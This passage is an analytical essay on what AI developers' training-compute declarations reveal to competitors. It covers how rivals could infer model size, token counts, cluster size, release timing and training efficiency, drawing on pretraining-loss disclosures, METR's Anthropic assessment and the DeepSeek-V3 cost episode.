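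### Correcting the ratio

All of these errors except overtraining are fairly small for the models in the table, so a rival should start by correcting r. The obvious choice is 400, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's August 2025 finding. The seven models from 2026 are a fair test of that ratio because a rival could have chosen it before any of them came out.

| Model | Active parameters | Error at r = 20 | Predicted at r = 400 | Error at r = 400 | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
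|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1.4 times too high | 126 billion | 3.2 times too low | 50 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 9.7 times too high | 17 billion | 2.2 times too high | 6.9 trillion | 15 trillion |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 4.7 times too high | 34 billion | 5% too high | 13.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 4.9 times too high | 35 billion | 10% too high | 14.1 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
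| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 3.5 times too high | 26 billion | 21% too low | 10.4 trillion | 8.2 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 4.3 times too high | 52 billion | 5% too low | 21.0 trillion | 20 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 5.8 times too high | 64 billion | 30% too high | 25.4 trillion | 33 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 11 times too high | 32 billion | 2.5 times too high | 12.9 trillion | 32 trillion |
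| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | 5.7 times too high | 30 billion | 26% too high | 11.9 trillion | 15.1 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 5.8 times too high | 42 billion | 30% too high | 16.8 trillion | 21.9 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 15 times too high | 16 billion | 3.4 times too high | 6.4 trillion | 21.9 trillion |

With the new ratio, the median error for the nine models from 2025 and 2026 falls from a factor of 5.7 to about 1.3. The new ratio makes the estimate much worse for Llama 3.1 405B, which belongs to an earlier period. Extrapolating Epoch AI's trend of 3.1-fold growth a year would put r at 1,240 by August 2026 and make the estimates worse for all four 2026 flagships.

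The two large errors that remain among recent models are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and K2-Horizon 36B-A4B, which their developers built to be cheap to run. A rival who knew that could assume a higher ratio of training tokens to parameters. Llama 3 8B had about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI puts Llama 4 Scout, Meta's small model from 2025, at 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP with 17 billion active parameters, which implies a ratio of about 2,400. With r at 2,000, the estimate drops to 14 billion for Flash (11% too high) and 7.2 billion for K2-Horizon 36B-A4B (53% too high).

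If the rival knows how much data the developer used for a sibling model, it can estimate more accurately by assuming the same D instead of using r. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and dividing Flash's compute by 6 × 33 trillion gives 12.6 billion active parameters, compared with an actual 13 billion.

Estimating total parameters requires one more assumption, the ratio of total to active parameters. In DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, that ratio was 18. Multiplying the corrected estimates by 18 gives totals within a factor of 1.75 of the true figures for Kimi K2 and the four 2026 flagships. That is closer than might be expected, since the actual ratios range from 10 to 33. But the method assumes the model is a mixture of experts. For EXAONE 4.0, which is dense, it would give a total nearly 19 times too high.

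### Estimating active parameters from price and speed

A rival can avoid guessing r if it can estimate N another way, such as from the developer's prices and the model's response speed, which anyone can observe. To generate a token, a chip has to read the active parameters from memory and do about 2 FLOP with each, so a model with fewer active parameters should be faster and cheaper to run. The rival could run open models of known size on similar hardware and extrapolate from their speed and cost.

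Speed is a poor guide to a model's size. In Nvidia's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active parameters, produced 5.9 times as much text per chip as GLM-5.1, which has 40 billion, and 4.8 times as much as Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion. If output were inversely proportional to active parameters, either comparison would imply that Nemotron had about 7 billion, an eighth of the real number. Nemotron replaces much of its attention with Mamba, a mechanism that needs less computation and helps most with long outputs like the ones in this test. Nvidia also ran it on different software from the others. The speed users see is that of a single reply, which also depends on how many requests the developer handles at once. Some systems also draft several tokens ahead, and the K2-Horizon team reports a speed-up of as much as 2.2 times from one such method with no change in the model's size.

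Price gives at best an upper limit on a model's active parameters, since a developer is unlikely to sell at a loss for long. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI priced Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at $15 per million output tokens and did not price it as a discount substitute for competitors. The model has about 104 billion active parameters, so generating a million tokens takes roughly 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP. On an H100 at 10% utilisation and an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.20. A rival who assumed the whole price covered computation would estimate 1.3 trillion active parameters, nearly thirteen times the actual number.

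Prices are more useful for comparing models from one developer. If a company sells one model at a tenth of the price of its flagship, the cheaper one is probably small and heavily overtrained, so a rival can reasonably choose an r nearer 2,000 than 400, even when the price isn't enough to work out N.

### What a compute total can and cannot pin down

If a declaration covers only pretraining, the compute figure determines the product of active parameters and tokens fairly precisely. To learn anything more, the rival has to add other information or assumptions. The 2026 models range from 248 to about 5,800 tokens per active parameter, so a single compute total is compatible with model sizes that differ by a factor of nearly five. Knowing that the model is a flagship narrows this to a factor of about 1.6, but only if the developer follows the same pattern as those in the table.

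A ratio of 400 may not hold for the largest models. All the models from 2025 and 2026 in the table used less than 10^25 FLOP, while the most interesting declarations would be for 10^26 or more. At 10^26 FLOP, a ratio of 400 implies 204 billion active parameters and 82 trillion tokens. That is about twice the 40 trillion tokens that Epoch AI's figures imply for Llama 4 Scout, and far more than any other model here. If developers run short of good data and stop at 40 trillion tokens, the same compute gives 417 billion active parameters and a ratio of about 100. They may instead repeat data or generate more of it. A rival can't tell from the total compute which of these a developer did, so its estimate of active parameters could be off by a factor of two for this reason alone.

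A compute total reveals most when either the parameter count or the token count is already public. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's article *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion total and 104.2 billion active parameters, but Moonshot AI has not disclosed its training tokens or chip-hours. If the company declared 2 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, dividing that by six times the active parameters would give 32 trillion tokens, with no need to guess r. Even with the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates, the result would be between 22 and 42 trillion. For this open-weight model, a declaration would therefore reveal roughly how much data was used in training, which the developer had chosen not to disclose.

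## What the date of a declaration shows about training runs and releases

A rival who knows how much compute a training run took and when it started and ended can estimate how many chips the developer used, usually to within a factor of two or so. The rival can also try to predict when the model will come out, but this is much harder because developers release some models within weeks of training them and never release others.

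### Converting compute to days

The length of a training run is:

duration = C / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the BF16 number format. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Utilisation is the least certain input. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections. At those rates the same run would take between 33 and 78 days. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, at most 20%, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts. If a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the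 rest to pretraining at 40%, pretraining would take 22 days and reinforcement learning 29. The run would then last 51 days instead of 29, with no change in the declared total.

The rival can estimate the size of the cluster by solving the formula for the number of chips instead of the duration. A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasted 90 days needed about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, or 43,300 at 30%. A developer using newer chips would have needed fewer, so the estimate is in H100-equivalents.

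Outsiders already make such estimates from much vaguer information. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated Anthropic's Opus 4.x models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the FP8 format, which he equated to 50,000 H100s. Because Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, he also considered a quarter of his earlier estimate, in BF16, on about 25,000 H100s. The cluster shrinks by only half because H100s run BF16 at half the speed of FP8. At 40% utilisation, either run would take 88 days.

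### Declaring before, during or after a run

The rival's time to respond depends on when the developer declares. The table below assumes the 29-day run, followed by 60 days of further training and testing before release.

| When the developer declares | What the rival learns | Days until release |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the run | Planned compute and start date | 103 |
| On the first day | Planned compute, and that the run has begun | 89 |
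| On the last day | Actual compute and, if it knows the start date, the size of the cluster | 60 |
| At release | The compute behind a model it can already test | 0 |

A rival with an equally large cluster, free to start at once, would also need 89 days to train and release a comparable model, so it could match the release date only if it learned of the run by its first day. With half as many chips, it would need about 118 days and would be two weeks late even with the earliest notice.

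Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Three months' notice, given at the start of a run, could therefore cover most of one American company's lead over another.

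Early declarations are less accurate because the developer may shorten, extend or postpone the run. A declaration on the last day gives the rival 29 days less notice but reports the compute the developer used.

The rules discussed earlier fall at opposite ends of the table. EU providers may have to notify the Commission before training starts, while California and New York require a report only when the model is released. Early notice suits a regulator that wants to examine a model before the public can use it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds in roughly this way, to identify models for notification and then closer evaluation. Rivals gain nothing from early notice if the regulator keeps it confidential.

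### The wait between training and release

After pretraining, a developer must do some further training before selling the model as an assistant. For the K2-Horizon flagship, this took 13.3 days. Testing, safety work and commercial timing further delay release. Denain and Wu assume that companies release a model one quarter after using the compute to develop it. This makes it easier to match accounts to models, but it doesn't fit every case.

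The best recent evidence on the wait between training and release comes from Anthropic. METR's November assessment of the company listed four unreleased models, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Anthropic finished training one of them in 2022, Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. By the time of the assessment, the 2022 model had gone unreleased for about four years, and Anthropic will presumably never sell access to it.

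Anthropic published a chart in December that includes three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. A rival can check whether the two lists overlap by comparing scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 on the chart, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), but METR gave it 174.5. Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on the chart, and METR gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 172.5. These two are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

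The chart's scores therefore run two or three points higher than METR's. Adding that to METR's 178.6 for Model 4 gives about 181, close to the 181.8 of the September internal model. If they are the same model, Anthropic had kept it unreleased for five weeks to three months when it published the chart. Anthropic's staff told METR that they were already working with Model 4 in October, so a rival waiting for a public release would miss the date when the model began to speed up Anthropic's research.

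The wait between training and announcement can also be short. The chart dates Fable 5.1 to August, and Anthropic announced it in September. If the chart's date marks the end of training, the wait was less than two months, and perhaps only a few weeks.

One pretraining run can also be the basis for several releases. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out between June 2024 and February 2025, have the same pretraining loss on Anthropic's chart. If all three started from one pretrained model, the last came out at least eight months after that model was ready. Mythos Preview and Fable 5, from April and June 2026, also share a loss value. Equal losses make a shared origin likely enough that a rival can't assume each release follows a new pretraining run, though they don't prove one.

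Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining a model after releasing an early version of it. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining. In that case the run has no single end date, so two honest developers could declare different dates for the same kind of run.

### What a series of declarations adds

A rival can use a series of declarations to compare the growth of a developer's compute with the industry's. Pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. At that rate, a developer that trains a new flagship every six months would use a little over twice as much compute each time.

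Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP in January, 10^26 in July, and then nothing until the following July, when it declares 4.5 × 10^26. Compute has kept to the trend, but the model expected the following January is missing. The developer may have skipped a generation to wait for new chips, the run may have failed, or the developer may have trained a model and not released it, as Anthropic did with the ones METR listed. If developers must declare only released models, rivals can't tell which of these happened. If they must declare every run, rivals would learn that an unreleased model exists.

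Dates also reveal changes in hardware, because dividing a run's compute by its duration gives the cluster's average speed. If one run uses 10^26 FLOP over 90 days and the next uses 4 × 10^26 over 80 days, the average speed has risen 4.5-fold. More chips, faster chips, better utilisation or a shorter number format could each explain the increase. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, whereas older chips are only twice as fast. A developer could therefore get nearly the whole increase by switching from BF16 to FP8 on the same Rubin cluster.

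Reinforcement learning can distort the growth rate. Epoch AI found that the compute for training reasoning models had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. If a developer's reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of its pretraining compute and grows tenfold while pretraining stays the same, the declared total rises by 82%. A rival who attributed this to a bigger pretraining run would conclude from the square-root formula that the model had grown by 35%, even though its size had not changed.

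Compute can also grow slowly while models improve quickly. According to 新智元, METR found that Anthropic's training compute grew more slowly after October 2025, while its models' gains on the capabilities index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. A rival who watched only the declarations would have thought Anthropic was slowing down. Nesov thinks Opus 5.0 may even have used less compute than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

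### Roadmaps that developers have already published

Developers have recently disclosed some of their plans without a treaty requiring it. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to work such as alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the company would postpone the run again if necessary.

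This is effectively a declaration made before the run, but without the compute figure. Nesov guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16, for a model bigger than Fable. That would take 88 days on 500,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. A run that began on 15 January would end around 13 April, or around 10 July with half as many chips. If Anthropic then took one to three months to release the model, it would come out between mid-May and mid-October.

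An official compute figure would do little to narrow that five-month range, which already assumes that Nesov's guess is right and comes from not knowing the size of the cluster or the wait before release. The figure would remove the risk that his guess is badly off. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8 for the first pretraining run of a 2027 frontier model, which would take twice as long on the same H100s. If Anthropic announced on 13 April that the run had finished, the range would shrink to two months, from mid-May to mid-July, even if it never disclosed the compute.

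One reader of the essay, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the delay was a real pause. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation and be moving its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The November internal model on Anthropic's chart is consistent with both this explanation and Amodei's account. Start and end dates for the last few runs would help outsiders see whether the gap before January was longer than usual. Dated declarations can therefore help to check a promise to slow down, though they would also show rivals the developer's training schedule.

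Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. Outsiders can't check this promise either unless they know the date training ended.

The charts of pretraining loss were bigger disclosures. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". It includes released models back to GPT-3.5 and an unreleased one from November. Anthropic's chart followed on 4 December, in Kaplan's article. The company's staff were already using its strongest internal model, the November one.

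Within days, outsiders used the OpenAI chart to date a change in the company's pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dates it to February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and a clear improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Cotra and colleagues plot the models by release date, so OpenAI must have done the pretraining earlier. If it released the first improved model one to three months after pretraining ended, that run would have finished between November 2025 and January 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of text was small.

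Anthropic has been more guarded about the future than the past. According to 新智元, the public version of METR's report has a table that Anthropic blacked out, which forecast its models' scores over the following months. A month later Anthropic published the scores of three unreleased models, but its chart stops at November. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish also accepts that disclosing compute puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, but he thinks the policy debate now matters more.

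### Research outside the final runs

Even a complete series of declarations would leave out most of a developer's research computing if it covered only the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went to uses such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They also estimated the share for two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing on the stock market. It was 12.3% at Z.ai, which had spent $216 million in a year, and 22.6% at MiniMax, which had spent $141 million.

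The MiniMax figure depends heavily on its video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without those models the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the research spending in the calculation still includes work on video. All three shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If a company spent 10% of its budget on final runs and its other research achieved half their utilisation, final runs would make up 18% of the FLOP.

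A rival could roughly estimate a developer's whole research budget by scaling up the cost of a declared run. A final run that cost $100 million would imply a budget of about $440 million if it took the same share of the budget as at MiniMax, and just over $1 billion if it took the same share as at OpenAI. The cluster size calculated from the run's dates is similarly limited, since it includes only the chips assigned to that run.

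The missing research matters because it produces new training methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A declaration that covered only a model's final run would omit all of this development work.

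Research compute may also explain a good part of Anthropic's recent progress. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for their experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on them. Under that model, a developer could speed up considerably by doubling its research compute, without declaring a larger run. A rival would learn of this sooner from the chip-hour shares that Dean and Larsen want companies to publish, because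 those include experiments.

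## What compute shows about training efficiency, and what rivals could do with it

Anyone can test a released model on exams, coding problems or other tasks, but outsiders usually don't know how much compute the developer used to train it. If the developer declares that figure, a rival can combine it with the test results to estimate how efficiently the developer trains.

### Efficiency multipliers

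If a rival needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and another developer declares 10^26 for a model that does equally well on tests, the rival learns that a third of the compute can be enough. It doesn't learn whether the reduction came from cleaner data, a different architecture or better reinforcement learning.

That factor of three is an efficiency multiplier, which is how many times less compute one training method needs than another to get the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies calculate it and illustrates with made-up numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, which relates compute to performance, to calculate that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model.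 Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a multiplier of about 3.3. Since the company also tripled its compute, its total progress equals a tenfold increase in compute with the old methods. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) calls this total the growth in "effective compute", and allows a team using the old methods about three months to adapt them to the bigger budget.

A rival doesn't have the other developer's scaling curve, so it has to use its own. It also can't assume the saving would be as large in its own runs, because many improvements work better at larger scales. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts gives a multiplier of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A small company that copied a leader's method might therefore gain much less than the leader did.

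Differences in counting rules alone can create a large apparent saving. The invented developer from the first section could declare 8 × 10^25 FLOP for final training alone or 17 × 10^25 for the whole project. If a rival compares its own whole-project compute with a declaration for final training only, a true multiplier of 1.4 will look like 3. Even under identical rules, the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates could make a true multiplier of 3 look like anything from 2.3 to 4.3. Overtraining, by contrast, makes a developer look less efficient than it is.

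A saving can also be public but unexplained. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment that its author wrote mostly with Claude, compares DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher matched their score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of their compute, even though it followed Kaplan's older and less efficient split between parameters and tokens. The commenter found no obvious cause in DeepMind's paper, though the training data is a plausible one. One test is weak evidence for a tenfold saving, but the case shows why knowing the size of a saving may not help a rival reproduce it.

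### The loss disclosures of late 2026

Test scores reflect pretraining and reinforcement learning together, so they can't show which stage became more efficient. Pretraining loss covers only the first stage, and AI companies had long treated it as one of their most sensitive secrets. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses for 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the help that publishing the figures would give competitors.

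Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's losses in reply, argued that loss would be a poor basis for limits. The table combines figures from both companies, as reported by 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the settings available to the public, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

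| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's November internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A rival can use these figures to infer where each company's gains came from. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss, so the gain must have come after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan argues from this that a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Loss fell substantially between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, so better pretraining probably contributed to the higher score.

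Competitors can also use OpenAI's figures to draw up a rough timetable of its progress. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. The company's internal model from November was at 0.732. Cotra and Denain fitted a trend in which loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early February 2027 and 0.68 in late March. The trend is based on less than a year of releases, so these dates could easily be wrong by months.

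Kaplan's second objection to a limit on loss also affects how far a rival should trust the figures. A developer can make its loss look worse without harming the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or by testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Developers had no reason to do it while loss was a private research tool, but a treaty limiting loss would give them one, and rivals would start to underestimate how good each other's pretraining was.

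### Why losses differ between companies

OpenAI's best released model has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's has 0.237, yet their capability scores are only three points apart. Most of the gap must come from how the companies measured loss.

Part of the explanation is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Loss is an average per token, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, its total loss is 760. A model that predicted the passage equally well but split it into 1,500 tokens would have the same total but an average of only 0.51. A company can also change how it divides text between generations. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it doesn't, even OpenAI's own early figures aren't strictly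 comparable.

Loss also depends on the test text. OpenAI used code from its own private codebase, and code is often more predictable than prose. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for differences in tokenization but not for differences in the text. A proper comparison would require running both companies' models, as they were before any reinforcement learning, on the same passages, but neither company sells access to those versions. A neutral verifier could run the comparison on new text that no developer had trained on.

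### Loss and compute together

A rival can measure one company's efficiency without comparing losses between companies, but it needs the loss and pretraining compute for several of that company's models, all tested in the same way.

Here is an invented example. A developer trains two models with the same methods. The first uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reaches a loss of 0.80, and the second uses 10^26 and reaches 0.76. Five times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.04. A year later the developer trains a third model, again with 10^26 FLOP, and reaches 0.72. The old methods would have needed about five times as much compute to get there, so the multiplier is 5. (Each further reduction in loss really costs a little more than the last, so the true multiplier would be somewhat higher.)

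OpenAI's competitors know that the company's loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, but without compute figures they can't tell how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Compute declarations for the models on the chart would largely answer this if they covered pretraining separately.

The calculation gives the wrong multiplier if the declared total includes reinforcement learning. Suppose half of the third model's 10^26 FLOP in the example went to reinforcement learning, and the first two models had none. Pretraining then used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the multiplier was 10, but the combined total would give 5.

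Kaplan believes better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one run, even if it placed no limits on the pace of its own research. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, speaking personally, also attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration to gains in compute efficiency. If they are right, the compute total is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, which users can test anyway. But it is still the missing figure needed to calculate efficiency.

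### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment suggest what a developer most wants to hide. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR couldn't publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimates of algorithmic progress are usually efficiency multipliers or something similar. According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason was that the redacted information could accelerate other developers.

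*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival who obtained the raw figures might not have known how to interpret them.

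METR could still publish that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. From that, a competitor already knows to look for the cause in research methods, staff or AI assistance. An exact multiplier would help it judge how much it could gain, and knowing the bottlenecks would help it work out how to achieve that gain. Anthropic gave one reason for all the redactions together, so that reason isn't evidence that the company considered a multiplier dangerous on its own.

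The company's view of what is sensitive can also change quickly. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. He had no inside information, but if he was right, Anthropic published in December what it had withheld a month earlier, after a competitor had released similar information.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million misunderstanding

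The clearest case of outsiders drawing conclusions from a training total is still DeepSeek's V3, for which the company published exact figures in December 2024. Its technical report listed 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, almost all for pretraining, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report also listed 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula.

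Llama 3.1 405B had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.5% for V3 and 88.6% for Llama), and V3 scored far higher on a mathematics test (90.2% against 73.8%). An efficiency multiplier of 11 or more would overstate DeepSeek's advantage over Meta, because V3 had also learned from R1, another DeepSeek model, whose training compute is not in V3's total. But much of the saving was real, and competitors could read how DeepSeek achieved it in the same report, which described V3's mixture-of-experts design, more efficient form of attention and 8-bit training.

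The stock market hardly reacted for a month after V3's chip-hours became public in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot soon became the most downloaded free app in the United States. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors seem to have taken the chip-hours seriously only once ordinary users could see how good the models were.

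Many readers then compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on AI as a whole, although DeepSeek had warned in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. If the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, as it did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole effort cost roughly $25 million to $58 million before salaries, four to ten times the reported figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers available to DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, at about $1.6 billion, though that hardware also served other projects and would last for years.

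Dario Amodei argued at the time that even the real saving was unremarkable. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year across the industry, so V3 was roughly on trend. Amodei ran a competitor and was making a case for export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play V3 down. Comparing a declared saving with the industry trend, as he did, is still the right method. On a fourfold trend, a threefold saving amounts to about nine and a half months of ordinary progress, so a rival should be surprised only if the other developer achieved it much sooner than that.

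### Which decisions would change

Knowing that a saving exists is most useful to a rival planning its next run. A rival that intends to use 10^27 FLOP would need only 3.3 × 10^26 for the same result if it first found the threefold saving. That would free 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 195 days of work for 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. With a one-in-four chance of finding the saving, the rival could use up to 49 days of that cluster's time on the search and still expect to break even on a single run. If it found the saving, it might still use the full 10^27 FLOP to train a stronger model.

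Other constraints can matter more than efficiency, though. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to a shortage of time, experimental compute and data for later training, which led OpenAI to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A competitor that took GPT-5 as a deliberate move to smaller runs, and cut its own plans to match, might have been responding to constraints it didn't share.

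Chip purchases probably change less. Within two weeks of the fall in Nvidia's share price, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, much of it for AI, and Meta kept to its plan of $60 billion to $65 billion. The companies that bought the most chips evidently didn't think V3 had made chips unnecessary. A more efficient method makes each chip more useful, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

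The effect on research priorities is harder to observe but may be the largest. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it showed that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more compute used for each answer, but it withheld the method. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, though it had probably begun before it saw o1, and it would have learned less from a compute total than from OpenAI's charts. Still, a team that knows a line of research has worked for somebody else can justify persisting with it through more failures. If the developer published a loss figure with the compute, the team would also know whether to look in pretraining or in the later stages.

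Competition can bring releases forward too. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI's Sam Altman praised R1 and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases." He was responding to a strong, cheap model that people could already use. No comparable case involves a compute figure on its own, so a declaration would probably affect release dates mainly through what rivals learned from it beyond the model's test results.

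### Does knowing more make a race more dangerous?

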